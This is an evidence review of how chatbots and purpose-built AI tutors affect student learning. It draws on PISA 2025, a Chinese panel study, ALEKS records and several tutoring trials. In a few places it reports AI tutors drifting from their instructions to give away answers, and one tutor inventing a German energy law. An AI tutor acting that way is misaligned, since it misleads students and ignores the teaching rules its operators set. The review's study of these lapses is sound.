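The answers ranged from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". The last purpose is vague because a student could be asking for an explanation, a practice quiz or a finished answer.

The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. This was the most common use, followed by research, then drafting and summarising. Only 14% of students never or almost never used a chatbot for any of these four purposes, and about one in five used one almost daily.

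In Viet Nam, 52% of students drafted text with AI at least once a week, while in 20 countries and economies more than half of students did so at most twice a year.

### Science scores by type of use

Students who did not use AI for a specific task, such as drafting, scored about 20 points higher in science on average than those who did. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning. The pattern differed by purpose:

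| Purpose | Non-users compared with users | Differences among users |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising or research | Non-users scored higher | Monthly and weekly users scored higher than rare or daily users |
| Drafting | Non-users scored higher | Monthly and weekly users had a smaller advantage |
| Help with learning | Non-users and weekly users scored about the same | Daily and occasional users scored lower |

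The largest score gap in the published accounts is for drafting with AI. After adjustment for socio-economic status, students who never or almost never used AI for drafting averaged 509 points and daily users averaged 481, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that students who used AI weekly to help them learn did better than everyone else, including non-users, but the OECD describes the scores of these two groups as similar.

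Family background does not seem to explain why non-users did better. Students who used no AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer homes than frequent users. Because richer students usually score higher, adjusting for background should increase the non-users' advantage.

### Lessons in checking AI answers, and curiosity

About six in ten students said their lessons had included tasks on judging the quality of AI-generated information. Among these students, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than those who used it less often or not at all. Bloomberg reported a 13-point gap between daily users who regularly did such tasks and those who did not.

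A note in the OECD chapter weakens this as support for teaching students to check AI answers. After adjustment for student and school background, these tasks had no average association with science scores. Richer students were more likely to report having them, which may account for much of the advantage. Tasks in checking online information of any kind were associated with higher scores, so general practice in judging sources may matter more.

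Daily users tended to report more curiosity than other users, whatever they used AI for, so frequent use doesn't simply go with disengagement. Results for non-users were mixed. Motivation to learn was generally highest among weekly users. Curious students may find more to ask a chatbot, or using one may make students more curious. The OECD says more research is needed to tell which.

### Why the PISA gaps do not show harm

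PISA tested and questioned each student once, so the results cannot show whether low scores came before or after heavy chatbot use. Students may turn to chatbots because they struggle with science. Schleicher (2026) raises this possibility in *PISA 2025*, his commentary on the results.

Students who used AI only once or twice a year to summarise texts or research topics scored lower than monthly and weekly users, and lower than non-users. Using AI so rarely can hardly have reduced their learning much, so these students must have differed in some other way. The pattern also reverses in Thailand and Macao, where students who drafted with AI weekly or daily scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates.

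Chatbots also cannot explain most of the long fall in PISA scores. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics. About half of the fall in reading came before the 2022 round, and so before ChatGPT. Schleicher reports that earlier tests of primary school pupils had already shown most of the decline in reading. He lists less reading for pleasure, digital distraction and absence from school as other possible causes. Students also said they had made less effort on the PISA test.

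Science scores allow a rough check on the size of any harm. If half of all students used AI for a task and each lost 20 points as a result, the average would fall by 10 points. The average science score in OECD countries fell by about 3 points between 2022 and 2025, and the OECD (2026) described it as stable in its press release. Better teaching could have offset a larger loss, but chatbots probably caused much less than the full 20-point gap.

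Some news reports ignored these limits. The Fortune article *AI is hurting student test scores* (Hong, 2026) began by saying the OECD had found that AI "has led to" lower scores, although it later quoted the OECD's caution about cause and effect.

### What Andreas Schleicher concluded

Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, called the PISA data on AI a "mixed bag" at best. He concluded that generative AI can support learning under certain conditions but often doesn't in practice, and that teachers and students should use it cautiously until the evidence improves. He compared the spread of AI in schools to giving children a new vaccine without clinical trials.

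Schleicher cited the January volume and its phrase "metacognitive laziness" to explain why chatbots might harm learning. PISA did not measure whether students had stopped planning or checking their work, so his commentary adds no new evidence for that explanation.

His public statements were sometimes stronger. Two days after the release, Euronews (2026) published an interview with him under the headline claim that AI was "hollowing out" young people's capabilities. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, he said AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch", and that it would hold students back where it "short-circuits the productive struggle of learning". This repeats the OECD's January argument, which the PISA results are compatible with but do not test.

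### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Testing how chatbots affect long-term learning requires following the same students before and after they start using them. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) does this for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by June 2025. The local education bureau supplied their marks for monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. Students downloaded and submitted their homework online, so the researchers could also see how long it took.

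Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. Before the first group started using AI, the two groups' average exam scores differed by only about 0.2% and followed similar trends.

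| Measure | Time since first use | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −19 minutes, from 64 |
| Monthly exam scores | 6–10 months | −20% |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% |
| High school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% |

The drop in monthly exam scores is close to the 17% drop found in Türkiye, but it covers all the main subjects and months of ordinary schooling. Scores fell most in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%) and least in Chinese (9%). Most experiments have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects with the largest losses.

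The results support the idea that losses add up, but not that earlier losses cause further ones. Monthly exams mostly test recent material, and the loss in them grew for about six months and then levelled off. If gaps in old material kept making new material harder, the loss in these exams should have kept growing. The loss in the entrance exams grew for about two years, probably because those exams cover several years of work. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already studied most of that material without it.

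### How far to trust the Chinese results

Students chose when to start using AI, and some might have started just as they were losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a drop of more than 20% over six months is extremely rare without AI, with only five such cases among students who weren't using it. Loss of interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

The size of the effect is still surprising. The drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in Türkiye. Part of the difference arises because averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between students than marks in one subject do. Measured against the spread within a subject, the effect is about half as large, but still more than three times the effect in Türkiye.

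Entrance exams provide weaker evidence than monthly exams. Students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not check whether users' and non-users' scores had followed similar trends before the users started using AI. The average loss was about 7% among everyone who had started using AI, including recent starters. The much larger two-year figures come from students who had started by mid-2023, when few others used AI and the tools were less capable.

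Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the harm to copying. About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users and got high marks for it, but did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores, which suggests that AI does little harm to students who keep working.

That comparison has a weakness. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in education, asked Strömberg how many AI users kept spending a long time on homework, and published the answer in *The 50 Percent Problem* (2026). More than five months after starting to use AI, only four students ever spent over 65 minutes on homework, and 65 minutes is barely above the non-users' average. Many of the hard-working AI users had therefore started recently, and their exam scores had not yet had time to fall. Riley concludes that AI is "fundamentally harmful" to learning, but the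 same data cannot show this either, because so few long-term users kept up their effort.

### Ten years of mathematics records

ALEKS, an American mathematics program, is the adaptive tutor on which students spent less time on some problems after ChatGPT's release. Its records provide a different kind of long-term evidence. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) did not know which students used AI. They therefore compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to copy because students must read a plot and move objects on the screen.

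In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no clear change in grade 5. In placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. If they had simply become better at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

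In supervised tests, the program also randomly assigned some questions on earlier material. On these, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so a 25% fall would take a student from 80% correct to 75%. FutureEd, an American education policy centre, instead described a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

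The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise and compatible with a fall of 2% to 44% in the odds of a correct answer. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. But in unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

The gap in study time widened each year as more students started using chatbots. Growth in the number of users would widen the gap even if each user's behaviour stayed the same, so the trend doesn't show that individual students' habits grew stronger.

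### Tests a week or six weeks later

Two randomised trials tested memory after a delay, with opposite results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who could use AI did better on a test taken without it, and still had a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The advantage lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

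In a trial by Barcaui, business students at a Brazilian university studied AI concepts, some with unrestricted use of ChatGPT. Those students scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a retention test about six weeks later (0.68 standard deviations). The blogger maroffo (2026) criticised a social media post that presented such losses as irreversible. A single test after six weeks cannot show whether a loss would last a year or grow with further use.

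### Whether students and teachers adapt

The Chinese study gives the best evidence on adaptation. Among students who had used AI for five months, the loss in monthly exams was about 25% in early 2023 but about 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were gradually adjusting. A forecast based on the first users would therefore exaggerate the harm to later ones, although 16% is still a large loss.

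Teachers may adapt slowly because the harm is hard to see. Most teach a student only one subject, where a 20% drop isn't unusual, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Homework marks can also mislead them. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks did worse in exams. The researchers suggest giving more weight to in-person exams and watching how long homework takes.

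Riley doubts that the improvement will continue. Companies now market AI agents to students, and an agent can complete an assignment with even less student involvement than a chatbot requires. The number of users may also have grown since June 2025, so the total harm could rise even as the average loss per user falls.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 138,386 students at a large American university from 2016 to 2025. If students were letting AI do their work, grades should have risen most in courses that relied on essays and take-home problems. The estimated effects on grades and on students' own sense of understanding were small, and depended on assumptions about how long the pandemic had affected grades. Students may have used AI less than many people feared, or teachers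 may have set harder work and marked it more strictly. We cannot tell from grades alone which explanation is right, or what students still knew a year later.

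## General-purpose chatbots compared with tools designed for learning

The OECD expects tools designed for learning to avoid the harm that ordinary chatbots can do, because these tools leave the work to the student. Students have learned well with them in several trials. But most of those trials compared the tool with a class, a human tutor or no extra help, so they don't show that it teaches better than an ordinary chatbot.

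### How developers make a chatbot teach

The simplest way to turn a general-purpose model into a tutor is to give it standing instructions. Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues did this with ChatGPT to make a tutor called PS2 Pal. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, they told it to write no more than a few sentences at once, reveal only one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. They also gave it the correct solutions and the feedback Kestin planned to give in class.

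Instructions alone are not a fully reliable way to make a chatbot act as a tutor. In chapter 2 of the OECD volume, Gašević and Yan cite research showing that language models follow their instructions inconsistently, so a chatbot tutor may start well and later give away the answer.

Developers can also fine-tune a model for teaching, as Google did when it developed LearnLM from its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 Flash. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM on Eedi, an online mathematics platform for schools. For each conversation, Eedi gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

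Fine-tuning has its own difficulties, because the training has to reward teaching rather than correct answers. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on tutors built from language models. In one experiment with simulated students, rewarding a tutor for getting problems solved quickly made it give away more solutions, while rewarding stricter teaching led to fewer problems being solved in the short term. In another experiment, training a model on conversations between students and tutors made it less accurate and worse at reasoning.

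Educational tools can also give teachers some control. According to the OECD volume, teachers could adjust how a tool behaves and comment on their students' conversations with it. Century Tech, a British platform, shows students which tasks their teacher assigned and which the AI recommended.

### An exchange with the Socratic Playground

In chapter 3 of the OECD volume, Li and Hu describe the Socratic Playground, a tutor that Hu helped develop. It runs on GPT-4 and, according to its developers' paper, *Generative AI in Education* (2025), relies on extensive prompt engineering (carefully written instructions).

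In Li and Hu's main example, a student writing an essay on whether the government should subsidise renewable energy argues that it should, because renewable energy is better for the environment. The tutor asks why this requires subsidies and can't be left to the market. The student answers that renewable projects might not attract investment otherwise, and the tutor asks for an example or evidence. After two questions, the student has a claim and a reason for it, and knows that the argument still needs support.

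The tutor chooses its questions using two lists, one of points that a good answer should include and one of common misconceptions. It compares each reply with both lists, and if it finds a misconception, the next question can address it. The method comes from AutoTutor, an older program that also taught through conversation, but whose developers had to write the dialogue in advance.

The tutor can also change its approach. In an exchange that Vincent-Lancrin showed in his Hong Kong lecture, a student supported subsidies but had "no idea" how to justify them. The tutor stopped asking for a reason, suggested that one might be related to climate change, and invited the student to develop that reason or think of another. A more confident student might get a counterargument, such as that subsidies distort the market.

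Given the same assignment, an ordinary chatbot would normally write the essay, including reasons, evidence and counterarguments. A student could learn from the essay by studying it closely, as with a worked example, but could also hand it in unread. The Socratic Playground makes this harder, but a student who kept claiming to have no ideas might still collect a good part of an outline.

Li and Hu tried the tutor with about 20 adults in Hong Kong, most of whom said its questions helped them think more critically. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they learned more than they would have with ordinary ChatGPT. Some users waited 5 to 10 seconds for a reply, and the tutor invented a German energy law. It also frustrated one participant by continuing to press a point they disagreed with.

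### The missing model of the learner

Developers built intelligent tutoring systems, such as AutoTutor, long before ChatGPT. Gašević and Yan explain that these systems typically have four parts:

- The domain model contains the knowledge to be taught.
- The learner model estimates what the student knows and how they are learning.
- The tutor model decides how to help.
- The user interface lets the student and the system communicate.

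Most generative AI tutors leave all four jobs to the language model. The model handles conversation very well, but Gašević and Yan found very little evidence that these tutors have a learner model.

A learner model can be quite simple. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a method from 1994, keeps an estimate of the probability that a student has mastered a skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose the estimate for solving linear equations is 50%. Students who have mastered the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the new estimate is:

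(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

After a wrong answer, the estimate would fall to 0.11. The full method also allows for what the student learns from each attempt. A tutor can use this number to decide whether to set another equation, go back a step or move on.

Without such a record, a chatbot has to judge what the student can do from the conversation. It may offer a hint to someone who has solved twenty similar equations, or withhold an explanation from someone who has never seen one. Scaffolding depends on this judgement, because a tutor can't withdraw help at the right time without knowing what the student can do alone.

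The gap remains in newer research. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 used an explicit model of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. One trial they describe suggests that adapting to students is worthwhile. In a five-month high school trial, Chung and colleagues combined a chatbot tutor with software that adjusted the difficulty of practice problems. Students whose problems were adjusted did better in a final exam, taken without AI, than students who received the problems in a fixed order.

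Gašević and Yan suggest that older tutoring systems might be more effective than the new ones. In two meta-analyses, the older systems had average effects of 0.42 to 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in a recent trial in Nigeria. But the Nigerian students used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, with guidance from teachers, so the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots designed as tutors.

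### The Harvard physics trial

The strongest result for an educational chatbot in the OECD volume comes from Kestin's introductory physics course. In autumn 2023, he and his colleagues randomly divided students into two groups for two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. In the first week, one group learned at home with the chatbot, PS2 Pal, while the other went to class, and the groups swapped the following week. In class, students solved problems together and the lecturer gave feedback, a method known as active learning. The home lessons used the same activities, and staff supervised them over Zoom. Students took a short test before and after each lesson.

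The median score after the lesson was 4.5 with PS2 Pal and 3.5 in class. Kestin and colleagues subtracted the median score before the lessons, 2.75, from both to get gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points, so they reported that students learned more than twice as much with PS2 Pal.

An independent re-analysis of their data, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), instead compared each student's score with their own earlier score. The median gain was 1.58 points with PS2 Pal and 1.21 points in class, a difference of about 30%. Adjusted for earlier scores, students' scores were about 20% higher after a lesson with PS2 Pal than after a class. The tutor still clearly outperformed the class, but the claim that it doubled learning depends on how one calculates the gain.

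The trial also had fewer students than the 316 the OECD overview gives as its sample. That figure is the number of test records, and students who completed both lessons have two each. The share of students with two records in the re-analysis implies a total of 194 students, of whom 122 completed both lessons.

The OECD volume gives two effect sizes for the trial, 0.63 in the overview and 0.73 to 1.3 in chapters 2 and 3. Both come from Kestin and colleagues. An economics blog post, *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), reports the 0.63 from the 2024 version of their paper. In a commentary written with the help of AI, Shimabukuro (2025) says the higher range comes from quantile regression, which the researchers used to avoid a ceiling effect.

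A ceiling effect occurs when many students score close to full marks. The test then can't measure how much more the best ones know, so the difference between the groups' averages comes out too small. Quantile regression compares the groups at particular points in the range of scores, such as the median, where fewer students may have reached the ceiling. The two figures therefore measure slightly different things, and 0.63 is safer to compare with other trials because they mostly report differences between averages.

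Students took the final test straight after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered weeks later. They were also Harvard undergraduates, and staff supervised them while they worked. Kestin argues that PS2 Pal succeeded because of its teaching instructions, but the trial didn't test this, because no students learned with ordinary ChatGPT, which lacks those instructions.

Kestin would use PS2 Pal to prepare students for class, not to replace classes. He told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that AI is good at introducing new material but not at anything that requires knowing a lot about a student.

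### Tutor CoPilot

Educational tools can also help teachers. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies that human tutors can send to students in online chats. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button, choose one of three suggestions and edit it before sending. The OECD overview describes the tool as a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, but the paper *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that turns experienced teachers' explanations of their decisions into instructions for a language model.

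Wang and colleagues tested it for about seven weeks in spring 2024 in a school district in the southern United States. They randomly gave some tutors access to it and analysed 4,136 mathematics sessions, involving 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. The main result was the share of sessions in which students passed an exit ticket, a short test at the end of a lesson:

| Tutors | Without Tutor CoPilot | With Tutor CoPilot | Difference |
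|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% | 9 points |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

The 9-point gain is therefore the figure for lower-rated tutors, as Gašević and Yan write in chapter 2. The OECD overview swaps the two figures. The paper's introduction may have caused the confusion, because it mentions both groups together and gives a gain of "up to 9 percentage points". Chapters 2 and 3 also report 900 tutors and 1,800 students, but the 900 includes tutors who later dropped out or had no sessions. Chapter 3 calls the children high school students, although most would have been between 8 and 12.

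Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking more often, while tutors without access gave more general encouragement, such as "Good job". This fits the idea that students learn more when they do the reasoning. Access cost about $20 per tutor a year.

Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement in end-of-year mathematics scores, which they had originally planned as their main measure. Students often changed tutors between sessions, so most had little contact with tutors who could use the tool, which made the trial a weak test of lasting gains. It is also weak evidence about educational chatbots that students use directly, because a trained adult decided what to send.

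### LearnLM in British schools

In the trial of LearnLM, human tutors also read every message the model drafted and could change it before the student saw it. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. When students got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of them received a written hint. The other 74 chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time.

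| Share of students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Any question on the topic after getting help | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56% | 61% | 66% |

The last row comes closest to measuring learning, because students had to answer a new question before getting help with it. Supervised LearnLM clearly beat written hints. Its estimated lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google, which makes LearnLM, and Eedi, which hosted it, ran the trial.

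Tutors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages with no changes or a change of one or two characters. They later found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. That is far fewer than one would expect from GPT-4's results in Türkiye, although LearnLM had explanations of each student mistake to work from.

Tutors edited LearnLM's messages most often because of pacing, which accounted for 44% of edits. LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a student had understood, and one tutor described students as asking, "Can I go now?" Tutors could end the questioning at that point. Without them, some students would probably have lost patience, so the results may not apply to LearnLM on its own.

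### Few trials include an ordinary chatbot

These trials tested very different kinds of help:

| Trial | Students | Adults involved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Grades 9–11, mathematics | Teachers taught the topic first | An ordinary chatbot, and no chatbot |
| Harvard | Undergraduates, physics | Staff supervised over Zoom | A class with active learning |
| Tutor CoPilot | Grades 3–6, mathematics | Tutors wrote to students | Tutors without the tool |
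| LearnLM | Ages 13–15, mathematics | Tutors checked every message | Human tutors, and written hints |

Only the Türkiye trial compared an educational chatbot with an ordinary one. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, the educational GPT Tutor did not harm learning, but its users learned no more than students without a chatbot. GPT Tutor gave students a larger boost during practice than GPT Base did, although Li and Hu write in chapter 3 that it did not produce the ordinary chatbot's "artificial performance boost".

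Gašević and Yan describe another direct comparison in chapter 2. They and their colleagues built VizChat, a chatbot that helps people understand charts of learning data. One version only answered questions, much like ChatGPT, while another also asked guiding questions. People understood the charts better with the guiding version, and the benefit remained after they lost access to it. This result supports the OECD's contrast more directly than the Harvard trial does, although reading charts is a narrow skill and the researchers were testing their own tool.

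A chatbot designed for tutoring may not improve learning, because the effect also depends on how students use it. In a study by Lehmann and colleagues, a ChatGPT-based tutor for the programming language Python had no overall effect on learning. Students who relied on it heavily covered more topics but understood them less well, while those who used it alongside their own work understood the topics better.

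Two chapters of the OECD volume contradict each other on Khanmigo, one of the best-known educational chatbots. In chapter 2, Gašević and Yan write that nobody had published a study of its effect on learning, though at least one trial was under way in Canada. In chapter 3, Li and Hu report that some trials found no significant difference in test scores between Khanmigo and ordinary web search. They add that students felt safer asking it "stupid questions" than asking a teacher. Neither chapter offers evidence that Khanmigo improves learning.

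Chapter 3 reports better results for two other tools. Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, raised scores in Ghana by 0.37 standard deviations for about $5 per student. At IU International University, students who used an assistant called Syntea finished courses in 27% less time with similar exam results. Li and Hu don't say whether students were randomly assigned to use Syntea, and students who were already working quickly may have been more likely to try it.

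Newer research often has the same gap. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes three trials of Medly, an AI tutor for revision, in English secondary schools. Students were randomly assigned to four weeks with Medly's material on a science topic or to a control group without access to it. This design can show whether Medly helps, but not whether it helps more than revising with ChatGPT.

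### Whether the improvements last

The OECD's web page makes its strongest claim when it calls the improvements from educational tools "sustained". In the Harvard and Türkiye trials, students took the final test the same day they studied. In the LearnLM trial, the final test was the first question of the next topic, and Tutor CoPilot had no clear effect on end-of-year scores. The five-month trial by Chung and colleagues is better evidence of a lasting benefit, but it compared two ways of ordering practice problems.

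The overview more accurately describes the evidence as limited and often lacking statistical power. Even in October 2026, only 34 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded measured a result for the learner or the task, and fewer tested learning or memory. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) also describes the evidence from classrooms as thin, and reports that most researchers evaluate such tutors with simulated students, expert ratings or automatic scores.

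These methods are quick and can show when a tutor gives away answers. But a simulated student may respond well to a question that a real student would ignore. If developers then train the tutor on the simulation, it may get better results there without teaching real students any better.

### Study modes

By September 2025, the best-known general-purpose chatbots had tutoring features. ChatGPT had a study mode, Gemini had Guided Learning and Claude had a learning mode. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi cite reviews of all three to support their view that AI systems still struggle to judge when to push students and when to ease off. Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

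The OECD's distinction between general-purpose and educational products has become harder to apply because a student can ask Gemini for guidance on one problem and a full solution to the next. The effect on learning depends on how the chatbot responds to each request, which a product's category no longer determines.

Educational tools can still differ from study modes in the information they have about a task. PS2 Pal and GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, and LearnLM had an explanation of the student's mistake. A study mode may have only what the student types or uploads, so the results of these trials may not apply to study modes.

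The other difference is that a school can give students a tool that only tutors, whereas with a study mode the student usually decides when the chatbot stops teaching and starts answering, often when a problem becomes difficult.

Researchers could find out whether study modes work by randomly assigning students to use the same chatbot in its ordinary mode, in its study mode, or in whichever mode they choose, then testing everyone without AI some weeks later. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the study mode teaches better, and the third group would show whether students keep using it when they don't have to.

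### When students can switch

Students in the main trials had little opportunity to switch from a tutor to a chatbot that simply gives answers. Those in Türkiye and Britain worked in class, and Harvard staff supervised the home lessons. None of these trials measured how often students would make that switch.

In the persistence experiments, most of the adults asked about their use of GPT-5 had used it mainly to get answers, which gives some idea of what people do when they can choose. Students preparing for an exam might choose differently, though those doing homework late in the evening might also use it mainly for answers.

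A tutor that withholds answers has to be useful enough that students keep using it. A stricter tutor could improve learning in supervised lessons but reduce it at home if more students switch to another chatbot. Teachers can reduce this risk by using such tools in class or by giving marks for explaining a solution as well as for the answer.

Estonia's AI Leap programme is giving all students in grades 10 and 11 access to educational tools in Estonian, developed with the country's education researchers, according to Vincent-Lancrin. Teachers get general-purpose tools and training. A public-private agency runs the programme, and Estonia plans to evaluate its impact.

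The evaluation will be difficult because everyone in both grades gets the tools, which leaves no similar group of Estonian students without them. Evaluators could compare exam results with those of earlier years, but ordinary chatbots have also improved since then, and most upper secondary students had already used AI for their studies by 2024. Evaluators would therefore need to record whether students use the new tools instead of ordinary chatbots or alongside them.

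## Which uses of chatbots the OECD treated as harmful or helpful

The OECD judges AI use by its purpose as well as by the product. Educational tools can help because their developers design them for learning, but the OECD says an ordinary chatbot can also help if a teacher builds the task around it. For example, ChatGPT may do harm when a student pastes in a worksheet but help when a class uses it to look for objections to a speech.

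In the OECD overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal give two reasons for keeping ordinary chatbots in lessons. Students can gain knowledge and skills from them in a well-planned task, and many will need such tools at work. The OECD wants teachers to plan the use of educational tools just as carefully.

### The verdict on each use

The OECD does not list its verdicts in one place, but the overview and chapter 2 support the following:

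| Use | Verdict | Reason | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting complete solutions | Harmful | Students skip the effort the exercise requires | Türkiye trial |
| Putting advice straight into one's work | Harmful | Students don't work out the problem or evaluate the answer | Chinese essay experiment |
| Having AI draft before thinking | Harmful | Writers need to start thinking for themselves first | MIT essay experiment |
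| Brainstorming | Helpful, with a risk | People still write the text, but their ideas become more alike | Story-writing experiment |
| Working with peers | Helpful if someone plans it | The chatbot has a set role in the group | Small studies of group work, Nigerian trial |
| Practising arguments | Helpful with training and a script | The chatbot supplies facts and objections | Indonesian study |
| Getting feedback | Helpful alongside a teacher | The quality is similar to a teacher's, but students trust it less | Pooled results of 41 studies |
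| Teaching the chatbot | Helpful | Students learn more than when studying alone | A programming study |
| Planning lessons (teachers) | Saves time, with a risk | Teachers may stop developing their skills | English trial with 259 teachers |

The harmful uses let students skip a step before trying it. In the helpful uses, students still produce something themselves, such as a story, a speech or an explanation.

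The evidence for the helpful uses is uneven. The overview has only one sentence on teaching a chatbot, about an experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues in which a chatbot played the learner. Explaining the material may have helped students remember it, but the comparison group studied alone, so the benefit could also have come from having a conversation partner.

In chapter 4, Strauß and Rummel describe several roles for a chatbot in group work. It can supply information, encourage quiet members to contribute or join the group as an expert. They consider a general-purpose chatbot unlikely to improve collaboration unless a teacher or developer gives it such a role. According to the OECD executive summary, students in some studies became much better at thinking critically and working together, while their knowledge of the subject improved less.

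### Learning English with Copilot in Nigeria

The OECD's best evidence for using an ordinary chatbot with a pedagogical purpose comes from Benin City. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in nine public schools there in June and July 2024. The students, typically aged 15, practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4 at the time.

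Students could attend two 90-minute sessions a week in a computer lab. A session went like this:

1. The teacher gave students a prompt on a topic from their regular English lessons.
2. Students worked in pairs at one computer, asking Copilot questions and doing exercises.
3. The teacher walked around and kept them on task, but did not teach the topic.
4. Students discussed what they had learned and what they had found difficult.

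Students used the prompts to instruct Copilot to act as a tutor, use examples familiar in southern Nigeria and help them learn without simply giving answers. This made Copilot similar to GPT Tutor in the Türkiye trial, except that the students entered the instructions themselves and could ask for something else at any time. The teachers, who had three days of training, were there partly to keep students from asking for something else.

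The researchers chose participants at random from students who had volunteered. They offered 657 students a place, while 671 continued with their normal lessons only. At the end, 759 students from the two groups took a test on paper. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 |
| English questions | 0.24 |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 |
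| School's own English exam | 0.21 |

The OECD volume reports only the 0.31 effect, which includes results on questions about AI. Students who had spent six weeks with Copilot were more likely to answer those questions correctly. The researchers' main measure was English, so 0.24 is the better figure for the programme's effect. The school exam may be the most convincing result, because the schools set it independently and it covered more than the programme had taught.

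De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The comparison sounds large because, by their figures, a Nigerian student normally gains only about 0.16 standard deviations a year.

Students with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained most. Some of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before. Girls also gained more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues warn that one girls' school with low earlier results may have influenced this finding.

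### What the Nigerian trial cannot separate

A student who attended every session got 18 extra hours of English, along with a partner, a teacher, a set of prompts and Copilot. The comparison group got none of these. The trial therefore shows that the whole programme helped, but not how much Copilot contributed.

De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains the gains, because human tutoring usually has little effect in large groups. But students might also have learned from practising English in pairs with a textbook. The researchers suggest adding a group that teachers tutor without technology.

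Testing the OECD's argument would also require a group that used Copilot without the prompts or the teacher. Only a comparison with that group could show whether the pedagogical purpose made the chatbot useful.

Many students also missed the final test. About 64% of those offered a place took the test, compared with 50% of the comparison group, so the students who took it may have differed between the two groups. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. It fell to 0.16 and became statistically uncertain when they left out the largest school, which had a third of the participants. But some students from the comparison group got into the sessions, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

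San Martin and Sajid (2025) reviewed *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, reran the analysis and reproduced every result. This rules out mistakes in running the code, but not the problems with the comparison.

### Practising arguments in Indonesia

The OECD overview describes a closer comparison by Darmawansah and colleagues in Indonesia. Students prepared and gave argumentative speeches in English as a foreign language. Some groups used ChatGPT and others used search engines, but all followed a script for working together and drew maps of their arguments. The ChatGPT groups also had some training in writing prompts.

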